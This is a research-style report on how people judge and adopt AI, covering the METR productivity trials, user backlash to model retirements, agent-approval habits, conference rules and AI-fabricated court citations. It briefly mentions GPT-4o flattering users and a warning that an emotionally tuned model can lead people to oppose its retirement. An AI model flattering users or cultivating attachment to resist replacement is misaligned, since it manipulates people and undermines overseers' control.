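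Charts with a logarithmic scale, like the one METR uses for time horizons, also help people judge exponential growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found that people's estimates were much more accurate with such charts than with ordinary ones. Similarly, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that 521 people asked to extend scatterplots did well with straight-line trends but underestimated exponential ones when the points were scattered around the curve, as they are in real data.

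Another remedy is to show people the inverse of a growing series. When Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, presented series that shrank instead of growing, the error became much smaller. People might therefore grasp AI progress better from the falling price of a fixed level of performance than from a rising score, though these experiments did not test judgments about AI.

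### From curves to separate releases

The growth rates in these experiments are similar to AI's. The Leiden students saw series that multiplied by 2.7 to 5 at each step, and METR's time horizons have multiplied by about 3.6 a year since 2019. A person with a β of 0.2 would treat a seven-month doubling time as if it were 35 months. The median expert forecasts on METR's 80% horizon imply that growth will slow by about that much after 2026.

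The match may be a coincidence, because an expert can have good reasons to expect a slowdown. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process would continue "uninhibited", so a low guess was a mistake. AI forecasters have no such assurance, so forecasts that turn out too low don't by themselves show that the bias caused them.

Most people also never see AI progress as a series of numbers. They see a chatbot in spring, a headline in summer and a colleague's agent in autumn. The newsletter One Useful Thing argued in 2026 that "we keep experiencing a steady doubling of capability as a series of shocks". This is plausible, but it is an opinion. The Leiden result suggests that a company may seem to improve more slowly if it releases many slightly better models than if it releases the same progress in a few big jumps. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing one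 group every model's output on a task and another group only every third model's.

Exponential growth bias is an error about the future, so it contributes only indirectly to Ruth's error about the present, by making her think she can't have missed much.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial of early 2025. The trial is the best-known evidence that trying an AI tool doesn't necessarily correct people's misjudgments of it.

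The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers from large, well-known open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve) and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the programmers had worked on their own project for five years. Each listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of 246 jobs to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time.

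Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

Outside experts' predictions were worse. The researchers asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists to predict the result and paid more for accurate answers. On average, the economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine learning specialists 38%. They had some reason for optimism, since AI had sped people up by 21% and 56% in earlier experiments on self-contained programming tasks.

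The programmers predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. A programmer does each job only once, either with AI or without it, and so never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Without such a comparison, even dozens of hours of practice can fail to correct a wrong belief.

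Recordings of the developers' screens suggest another reason. With AI available, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem to take less time. However, the researchers found only mixed evidence that developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

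Becker and colleagues randomly assigned permission to use AI, so their results support the conclusion that AI caused the slowdown for these programmers using these tools. The finding may not apply to programmers generally, because these programmers knew their code extremely well and worked to high standards on projects averaging more than a million lines, which left the tools little to add. The researchers thought AI might make people much faster when starting new projects.

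The evidence for the finding about belief is weaker because all 16 programmers used AI, with no randomly assigned comparison group that only imagined using it. The trial shows that people can still badly misjudge a tool's effect after many hours of use, but it doesn't show that use never corrects such errors. A large enough effect may be hard to misjudge.

This error was also in the opposite direction from Ruth's. Both experienced users and experts thought AI was more useful than it was, at a time when forecasters were underestimating how fast its test scores would rise.

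### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second round in August 2025. METR (2026) reports results from 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first round. These returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speed-up.

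METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the experiment measured, because the programmers who valued AI most had begun to avoid the experiment. Some declined to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI.

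Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. If he submits all ten to an experiment, the average saving is 18.5%. If he leaves out the three where AI helps most, the experiment measures a saving of 5%, even if the researchers randomize the remaining jobs properly.

Time became harder to record because some programmers worked on another job while an agent ran. One programmer finished none of the jobs he had to do without AI.

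An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to correct for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. It deliberately uses assumptions that favor a high estimate, so the figure shows how much selection could matter and is not a best guess. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed up programmers materially, and that this way of testing them has become unreliable.

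METR staff have since turned to other kinds of evidence, which rest on more assumptions. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line of code is worth as much as it used to be, the eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic reports means coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, though he notes that others at METR disagree. The assumption about the value of each line is the weakest part of his argument, because in the 2025 trial programmers with AI wrote 47% more code for a job of the same expected length.

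The follow-up didn't repeat the comparison between programmers' beliefs and the measured results. If returning programmers still thought in late 2025 that AI saved them 20%, they would have been about right, because the technology had improved while their belief stayed the same. People who still quote the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI have expectations that are about a year and a half out of date.

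### Judging a machine by its mistakes

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the experiments that gave "algorithm aversion" its name. In several of them, people predicted how well business school applicants would do as students, and a statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned participants to first see the accuracy of the model's forecasts, the human forecasts, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's future predictions would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

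People more readily forgave similar mistakes by the human. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people who hadn't watched an algorithm fail gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person, so this isn't a general dislike of machines. In a follow-up study, Dietvorst's team found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its answers, even slightly.

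Ruth's reaction to the invented reference looks like algorithm aversion, but OpenAI has since replaced the model that made the error. Dietvorst's participants judged a fixed model, so its past errors were a fair guide to its future ones, and their mistake was to ignore that the human was worse. The experiments can explain why Ruth left, but they don't show whether she would return if told there was a new version, or how many good answers would make up for one invented reference.

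People who keep working with a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, according to a mathematical analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan that Qi and Wang cite. A supervisor who overrules the machine often can't see whether it would have been right. Qi and Wang also cite evidence that people can trust AI too much, including a study in which wrong AI output led radiologists away from diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

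### From one answer to other abilities

After a chatbot has answered one question, people guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) calls this the human generalization function and measures it by asking people who have learned how a model did on one question to judge how it would do on another. Their judgements were regular enough for a computer to predict. But language models don't succeed and fail in the patterns people expect, and when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it.

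An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a correct answer earns $1 and a wrong one costs $9. An older model makes such obvious blunders that people trust it with only ten easy questions, and it earns $10 by getting them all right. A newer model solves a hard legal problem, so people assume it can also handle simple counting and give it 30 questions. It gets 26 right and four wrong, for a loss of $10. The newer model may be far more capable, but people misjudged where it would fail because they had seen it solve the legal problem.

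The study looked at people in aggregate, and each judgement followed a single question and answer. People who have used a chatbot every day for a year may generalize better. The study also predates reasoning models. The paper recommends collecting such judgements repeatedly, because people's habits may change as they get to know the technology. The models' failures have also changed since then, so the specific mismatches of 2024 are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, though the mechanism would still apply to any model whose abilities are uneven in unfamiliar ways.

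### Which kinds of updating have causal support

The firmest result is that people's estimates of growth depend on how it is presented. People estimate growth more accurately from doubling times than from growth rates, and prompting them to work through the doublings one by one improves their estimates further, at least for the few minutes that the experiments lasted. There is also good causal evidence that people are less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. No experiment described here shows that ordinary use makes people's beliefs about AI more accurate.

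Evidence that better information changes views on policy comes from the pandemic and may not carry over to AI. Nearly everybody agrees that it is bad news when cases double faster. But if adults learned that AI agents could now do a week's work, some might want stricter rules and others might want to buy the product, so even the direction of the average effect on policy views is hard to guess.

A direct test would randomly assign people to see what current models can do, what models could do two years ago, or nothing, and then measure their forecasts, trust and views on regulation. The researchers would need to ask again some months later, preferably after another major release, to find out whether people had learned a fact about one model or had begun to expect change. They would also have to choose the demonstrations carefully, because a chart that extends AI progress to 2030 depends as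 heavily on assumptions as a projection of retirement savings does. Goda, Manchester and Sojourner (2012), in *What Will My Account Really Be Worth?*, sent people projections of their own retirement savings and found that the assumptions behind them influenced how much people saved.

An office could also give its staff the comparison that METR's programmers lacked. Ruth and her colleagues could list 40 memos, flip a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and record how many minutes each one takes, including review. In a few weeks they would have a rough measurement to compare with their impressions, though they might not believe it. METR's programmers gave their final estimates without knowing the measured result, so we can't tell from the trial whether seeing it would have changed their minds.

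## What users do when models change

When a company replaces a model, millions of people have to respond to a real change rather than to a task a researcher chose, and some of what they do leaves a record. They praise or complain in public, a few campaign to get the old model back, and company logs show what work they give the new one.

### Praise and complaint on Reddit

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI, from October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to identify every company, product and version named in each post, working from a list of 189 entries and without guessing at models the post didn't mention. It found at least one in 363,546 posts. The researchers checked 397 posts by hand and found that the language model had picked out 83% of the 601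 mentions exactly as users wrote them and had almost never assigned a mention to the wrong company.

A language model also labelled each post as positive, neutral or negative if it named only one model. Three people labelled 150 posts, and the language model scored 0.82 against their majority view, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many individual labels must therefore be wrong, but these errors matter less when measuring large shifts across thousands of posts.

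The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the neutral share accounted for most of the corresponding decline. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about Anthropic fell from 49% to 27%, and the positive share rose from about 20% to 35%.

OpenAI's models improved greatly over those three years, so the mood on Reddit wasn't following capability. Users may have come to expect more. The people posting may also have changed, from curious people in 2022 to paying customers in 2025 whose work had just been interrupted. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts rather than following individuals, so their data can't separate these explanations.

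For each release, they compared posts about that company's models in equal periods before and after the release date. The length of these periods depended on how often the company released models, and averaged 104 days for Google. The table shows some of the largest changes, in percentage points.

| Release | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
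| Gemini 2.5 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

People were reacting to more than a better model. Claude Code, a coding agent, became generally available at the same time as Claude 4. It came up in 13 of 100 posts sampled from the themes that faded after the release and in 64 of 100 from the themes that grew. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, drew so much attention that the number of posts rose from 119 to 2,253, and many of the new posts complained about errors and downtime. Because the group of people posting was so different, a 16-point rise in the share of negative posts doesn't show that anyone had changed their mind about DeepSeek.

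What people talked about changed most when GPT-4o launched in May 2024, when the share of posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points. OpenAI's demonstration of live conversation by voice and video had raised users' expectations, and they wanted to know why they couldn't have it yet.

Reddit is a poor sample of the public. Its AI communities attract technical people and early adopters, and people have more reason to post when something breaks than when it works. AI may have written some of the posts. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and left would not appear in the data.

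### How OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice

GPT-5 was poorly received in large part because it replaced GPT-4o. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users. Within hours, thousands of people had posted petitions and protests, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within 24 hours. OpenAI later explained that some of these customers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

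*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts made on X with the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read them all and found two kinds of dependence on the model.

About 13% of the posts described practical dependence. These users had learned GPT-4o's quirks, worked out how to phrase their requests and built routines around the answers. One, who ran a creative business, called losing the model without notice "a huge blow". Much of what these users learned and built is specific to one model and may be of little use with the next, even if the next one is better.

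Emotional dependence appeared in about 27% of the posts, and 6% expressed both kinds of dependence. Emotionally dependent users treated the model as a particular individual. One, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai thinks this is why few protesters talked about moving to a competitor. Users whose companion exists only inside one company's model can't take it elsewhere, so they can only put pressure on the company.

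These shares describe committed protesters. The posts came from 381 accounts, which averaged nearly four posts each, and people may exaggerate their grief or anger for an audience. But the reaction extended beyond one week and one language. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts from the movement into themes, one of which covers notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacement was ready. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

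Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. Among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% (16 of 31) also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. This fits Lai's explanation but is weak evidence that losing the choice caused the protest, because the sample is small and a person who says OpenAI "forced" a change on them is probably already thinking about rights.

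The protesters had expected the old model to stay, and they were wrong. OpenAI ran ChatGPT as a service whose parts it could replace whenever it had better ones, while these users thought they had a particular tool or companion, which for some a paid subscription had seemed to guarantee. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," and many protesters had tried GPT-5 and disliked it, so out-of-date beliefs about AI don't explain the protest.

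The protesters may have been wrong about what they had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that later models had turned cold and concluded that something other than empathy had changed. It also cites another researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. GPT-4o was known for telling people what they wanted to hear, so a developer that kept every well-loved model might be keeping some because they flatter users.

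On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models had the warmth and customization users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure understates the remaining demand. Only paying subscribers could choose a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, it would also be hundreds of thousands of people. The large majority on GPT-5.2 included everyone who had accepted the default.

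OpenAI changed how it retires models after the August protest. In November 2025, it gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-5. It also kept the GPT-5.1 models in ChatGPT for about three months after releasing GPT-5.2, the sort of overlap Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, institutions can also turn on selected older models in their workspaces for a limited time. But OpenAI gave 15 days' notice the second time it retired GPT-4o, the model people had protested about, though it had labeled the model "legacy" since August. In its January statement, OpenAI promises to be clear about what will change and when, but it doesn't set a minimum notice period like the 60 days Anthropic gives its customers.

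### How much capability people leave unused

When a better model arrives, most people keep using AI for much the same things, or still don't use it, and they neither protest nor celebrate. Unused capability, the difference between what available models can do and what people use them for, is hard to measure because both are uncertain.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular analysis of how people use Claude, measures "theoretical exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do in principle. It also measures "observed exposure", the share that people already do with Claude. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) added a third measure by asking users what share of their own tasks AI could do entirely on its own today.

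In a hypothetical job with 20 tasks, a language model could in principle do 16, people who hold the job say AI could do nine, and Claude's logs show people using it for five. The unused capability is 11 tasks measured against the model's theoretical capability and four measured against the workers' estimate. Anthropic found the same ordering in its data, where users' own estimates were usually above observed exposure and below theoretical exposure.

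About 30% of the roughly 9,700 Claude users who answered the survey had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic also left out people with fewer than five sessions, and observed exposure does not count anything people do with another company's AI. The measures therefore show that some capability goes unused, but not how much.

A cleaner comparison is between people using the same model in different products. Anthropic rated how much users left to Claude's judgement in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Conversations in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than those in the chat and office products, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. For example, a typical blog post took 13 exchanges in the chat and office products but one instruction in Claude Code. When both ran on Claude Sonnet,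 a gap of 0.26 points remained. The model therefore can't be the whole reason that chat users delegate less, though people who choose a coding agent also differ from those who prefer to chat.

Chat users also tend not to use the best model. Claude Opus, then the most capable line in wide use, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of conversations in the chat and office products.

Estimates of the share of work done with AI vary even more. By the end of 2025, AI was assisting with 5.7% of work in the United States, according to the figure used to score the expert panel's forecasts. In August 2025, engineers and researchers at Anthropic said they used Claude in 60% of their work. The tenfold difference is too big to come from definitions alone, although the two figures count different things and software is the kind of work AI does best.

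The gap inside and outside the company has probably grown since. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 AI agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour an employee did. Businesses that build their own software on Claude were also delegating heavily by September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of their use followed "automation patterns", which often meant handing over a whole task.

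### Trust in agents grows with practice

By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a program. Users can switch to automatic approval, so the logs give a measure of their trust. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

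Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when it goes wrong.

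These figures compare people at different stages, so they don't show that each person relaxes with practice. Suppose 100 people start, of whom 20 always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious ones give up on the product, 20 of the remaining 50 approve automatically, so the share doubles from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. The most experienced group also consists of unusually heavy users. Anthropic counted only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published in mid-February, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day.

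Other research makes it more plausible that users' habits really do change. Some software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become more willing to grant permissions as they got to know an agent. In the accompanying survey, 57% said they were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. But more than half would never give an agent full control of the computer, and 23% would never let it delete files.

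These limits look more like norms than the approval rates do. An approval rate measures a habit, and a habit becomes a norm when people expect it of one another, which logs can't show. A colleague could hold someone to a rule like "Never give an agent full control." Some tools already enforce such rules. GitHub's coding agent can save changes to a separate branch of a project but can't put them straight into the main version.

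Developers have similar ideas about what would justify giving agents more freedom. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 66% of their answers mentioned reliability, such as an agent checking its own work, and 59% mentioned fixed limits on agents, a visible record of their actions or an easy way to undo them. Approval may not be a sign of trust, since developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree that they had approved code they didn't fully understand.

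Offices can't just copy programmers' habits. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers, and no other field had more than a few percent, so most professions have had little practice with agents. Programmers can also usually restore an earlier version when an agent makes a mistake. Ruth's office can restore a spreadsheet, but it can't unsend an email to a member of the public. Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, but that share could rise as agents spread to jobs like hers.

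For now, the programmers' emerging norm conflicts with the formal one. Georgia's policy requires qualified staff to review all AI-generated content before official use, while experienced Claude Code users have moved away from checking each step. An office could reconcile the two by reviewing the finished work and keeping a log of the steps, but the policy leaves agencies to work that out.

### People who don't know, and people who know better

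People may leave capability unused because they don't know what models can do. If so, use should grow with experience, even when the model stays the same. Alternatively, they may know what models can do but have good reasons not to rely on them. In that case, use should grow when AI becomes more reliable, cheaper or less risky to take responsibility for.

Anthropic's agent data give some support to the first explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, without jumps at each new release, so Anthropic argues that models could already handle more independence than people gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". People also seem to get better results the longer they use Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill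 builds over time*, though people who got bad results may have stopped using it.

The evidence for the overhang is inconclusive. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so the trend depends on who is using the product. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, but Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they may have intervened less because Claude needed less help.

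Several findings count against ignorance as the main explanation. Claude users in the June survey already said that AI could do more of their work than people appear to give it, based on the logs. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), Sacher and colleagues' survey of 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff found that both groups had similar views of what AI can do today but disagreed much more about the future. If the public rates current AI about as highly as the people who build it, a lack of information can't explain most of the difference in use. But people can rate AI highly in general without knowing how to use it for a particular tedious job.

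oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that 75% of Americans judged AI at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even where they rated it highly. This fits neither explanation very well. A worker who expects AI to take her job has a reason not to help it along, whether or not its answers are correct.

Even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce, so human attention has become the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes interviews with people at 58 businesses that use Claude, where the most valuable uses often required reorganizing roles and workplaces, as the history of the electric motor would suggest. In the June survey, workers with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could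 do about ten percentage points lower than beginners did. People most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation as things AI would never manage. Experienced workers may overrate their own importance, but they also know more about what can go wrong.

Even a very capable model may not be worth using if its mistakes are serious enough. Suppose a report takes Ruth an hour by hand. An agent gets it right 80% of the time, checking takes her 15 minutes, and she redoes the failures herself, so she spends an average of 27 minutes per report. But suppose she also misses a serious error in one report in 100, and each such error takes the office 100 hours to fix. That adds an average of an hour per report, bringing the total to 87 minutes. If her own reports never contained such errors, she would be better off without the agent.

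If a better model cut those missed errors to one in 1,000, they would add only six minutes, and the agent would again save her almost half the time. The office might not notice the improvement, because errors that rare hardly ever show up in one person's work, and it wouldn't learn of it from a benchmark score either.

The two explanations therefore overlap, because people can have a good reason for not using AI and then fail to notice when it stops being good. For businesses and experienced professionals, the evidence favours practical reasons, especially the effort of checking its output and the need to reorganize work. For occasional users, not knowing that AI has improved probably matters more, because they rarely try the better models or products. Ruth belongs to both groups. She was right not to trust AI with references in February 2025, but she hasn't checked one of its references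 since.

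## Case studies of research, courts and education

Whether a professional may rely on AI often depends on rules that other people wrote. Researchers, lawyers and teachers have all had to rethink some of their rules since ChatGPT appeared, because all three used a finished document as evidence of the work behind it. When a mathematician published a proof, colleagues assumed that she understood the problem. Judges assumed that lawyers had looked up the cases they cited, and teachers assumed that students had thought about their essays. AI can now write these documents for people who haven't done that work.

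### A computer science conference changes its rules

Theoretical computer scientists prove theorems about what computers can and can't do efficiently, and they publish mainly at yearly conferences. At the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a committee of researchers picks the best papers and their authors present them. STOC moved to anonymous submission in 2023, and its *Call for Papers* for 2026 still describes double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. Authors could submit as many papers as they liked, but they held back their weaker work because they knew the committee's standards were high.

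That restraint depended on authors who knew the field, but by the summer of 2026 authors no longer needed to know it. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic treats it as nearly beyond dispute that AI can solve research problems in the field from a single prompt, and asks what a paper is then worth. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that its AI had fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. They put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, which is less than many researchers spend on travelling to a conference. By early December, djbinder (2026) had counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

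The effect reached other conferences before October. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions rose by 50% in a year at one theory conference, SODA, and by 66% at another, ITCS. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, submissions went from 20,000 to 60,000. STOC's committee of 99 researchers expected a similar rise. They worried about the number of submissions, mediocre papers, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. After what they call intense debates, they voted for a set of new rules, which they presented as experiments. The rules were public by 23 September, ahead of the 2 November deadline.

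No author may appear on more than five submissions. Authors give their names so that they stand behind the work. The organizers publish every submission, which should discourage half-finished drafts and lets reviewers put a paper into an AI tool without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI, and the committee expects them to disclose how. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it, and a paper without one counts as withdrawn. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but require them to give the talk themselves, on camera.

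On 3 November, the day after the deadline, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The total exceeded that range even with the rules in place, but this doesn't show that they failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. However, a cap of five papers per author restrains only the most prolific authors and wouldn't prevent a surge from many newcomers submitting one paper each.

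If three committee members read each paper, each member would read about 50 papers out of 1,665, compared with 24 out of 800. Watching every video once would take another 555 to 830 hours, so reviewers don't have to watch them. They may still reject a paper solely because of a poor talk, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's assurance that it mainly evaluates the paper. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow welcomes the video as a check that at least one author understands the work. But he worries that it will hurt non-native English speakers, and that the cap will hurt students whose adviser has many other papers.

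The disclosure rule has a more basic problem. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, understands that authors won't be penalized for admitting that AI supplied both the questions and the answers. They therefore have no reason to lie, but he can't see how anyone is supposed to use the information. If the committee used it to choose papers, disclosure would have a purpose, but authors would have a reason to hide the truth.

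### Whether understanding still matters, and how to hire for it

An author's understanding doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, but STOC's committee cares about it because researchers come to learn from the speakers. Aaronson (2026) argues more broadly in *The Mathocalypse* that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they would find further uses for them, some practical. He concedes that this argument fails for anyone who is happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned OpenAI for the release because mathematicians hadn't asked for it. Aaronson finds that objection absurd, though he wants researchers to press AI companies to behave better.

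Understanding matters more directly in university hiring, because the university is paying for the person's future work. Theory departments already had trouble telling who did what, since papers in the field list authors alphabetically. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, adds that many recommendation letters now also seem to be AI-written, and that candidates will word their AI disclosures carefully once departments start judging them.

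He recommends a statement in which a group of theory faculty make two proposals. Departments should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They should also test much more thoroughly whether the candidate understands those works, for instance in a "chalk talk". A candidate with 20 recent papers would then have no advantage over one with three equally good ones. Under the cut-off date, older papers count as reliable evidence of human work, which is reasonable for somebody applying this winter. In five years, nearly everything a young candidate has written will date from after the cut-off, so the limit of three will matter far more than it does now.

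The statement is advisory, so departments can ignore it. Fortnow complains that the field needed AI to make it put quality first. For years, researchers had been cutting their work into the smallest publishable pieces because hiring committees counted papers. That norm was already working badly, and AI made it much easier to exploit.

### Courts and the invented case

American courts had a suitable rule long before ChatGPT. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Judges could usually assume that a cited case existed, because inventing a convincing one was dishonest and took a lot of work.

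ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. On 1 March 2023, lawyers in a New York lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases. One of the lawyers responsible said he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of search engine. In June the judge fined them $5,000. By then Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, had issued a standing order for cases in his own court. From 30 May, it required lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against a traditional legal source.

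Rules for the whole profession took longer. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, proposed a similar certificate in November 2023 but dropped the idea in June 2024, after lawyers objected that their existing duties covered the problem. In July 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers in an ethics opinion to check AI output as carefully as the tool and the task require. In June 2025 the High Court in London, after seeing two more sets of fictitious citations, warned that offenders risked contempt proceedings and said that guidance alone wasn't enough.

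Lee, a barrister who tracks false citations and other AI hallucinations in UK cases, reached 100 cases on 28 October 2026 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), up from 76 eight weeks earlier in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Lee's count is higher partly because it includes suspected cases and covers the whole of the UK. Neither count includes fabrications that nobody noticed.

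Penalties have meanwhile become heavier, as AFP reported in June 2026 (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*). In one case, a federal judge found fictitious citations in three of a California lawyer's filings, barred the lawyer from representing clients in an insurance dispute, and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

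The number of court filings that cite invented cases could be rising even if sanctions work, because far more people now use AI. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 lawyers used it for research in 2023 and one of them cited an invented case. If 500 use it now and five cite invented cases, the number of failures has grown fivefold, but the share of users responsible for them has fallen from 10% to 1%. To tell whether sanctions changed behaviour, researchers would need to know how many filings involve AI, or compare courts that punish harshly with similar courts that don't.

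Sanctions against lawyers also don't reach most of the people making these errors. The Guardian, quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, attributes most of this year's AI errors in British courts to people without legal qualifications who represent themselves, often in employment tribunals. They have no licence to lose and little reason to follow news of lawyers being fined in New York. Some may also harm their own cases by confiding in a chatbot as if it were a lawyer. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with a chatbot aren't privileged, so a litigant may have to show them to the other side.

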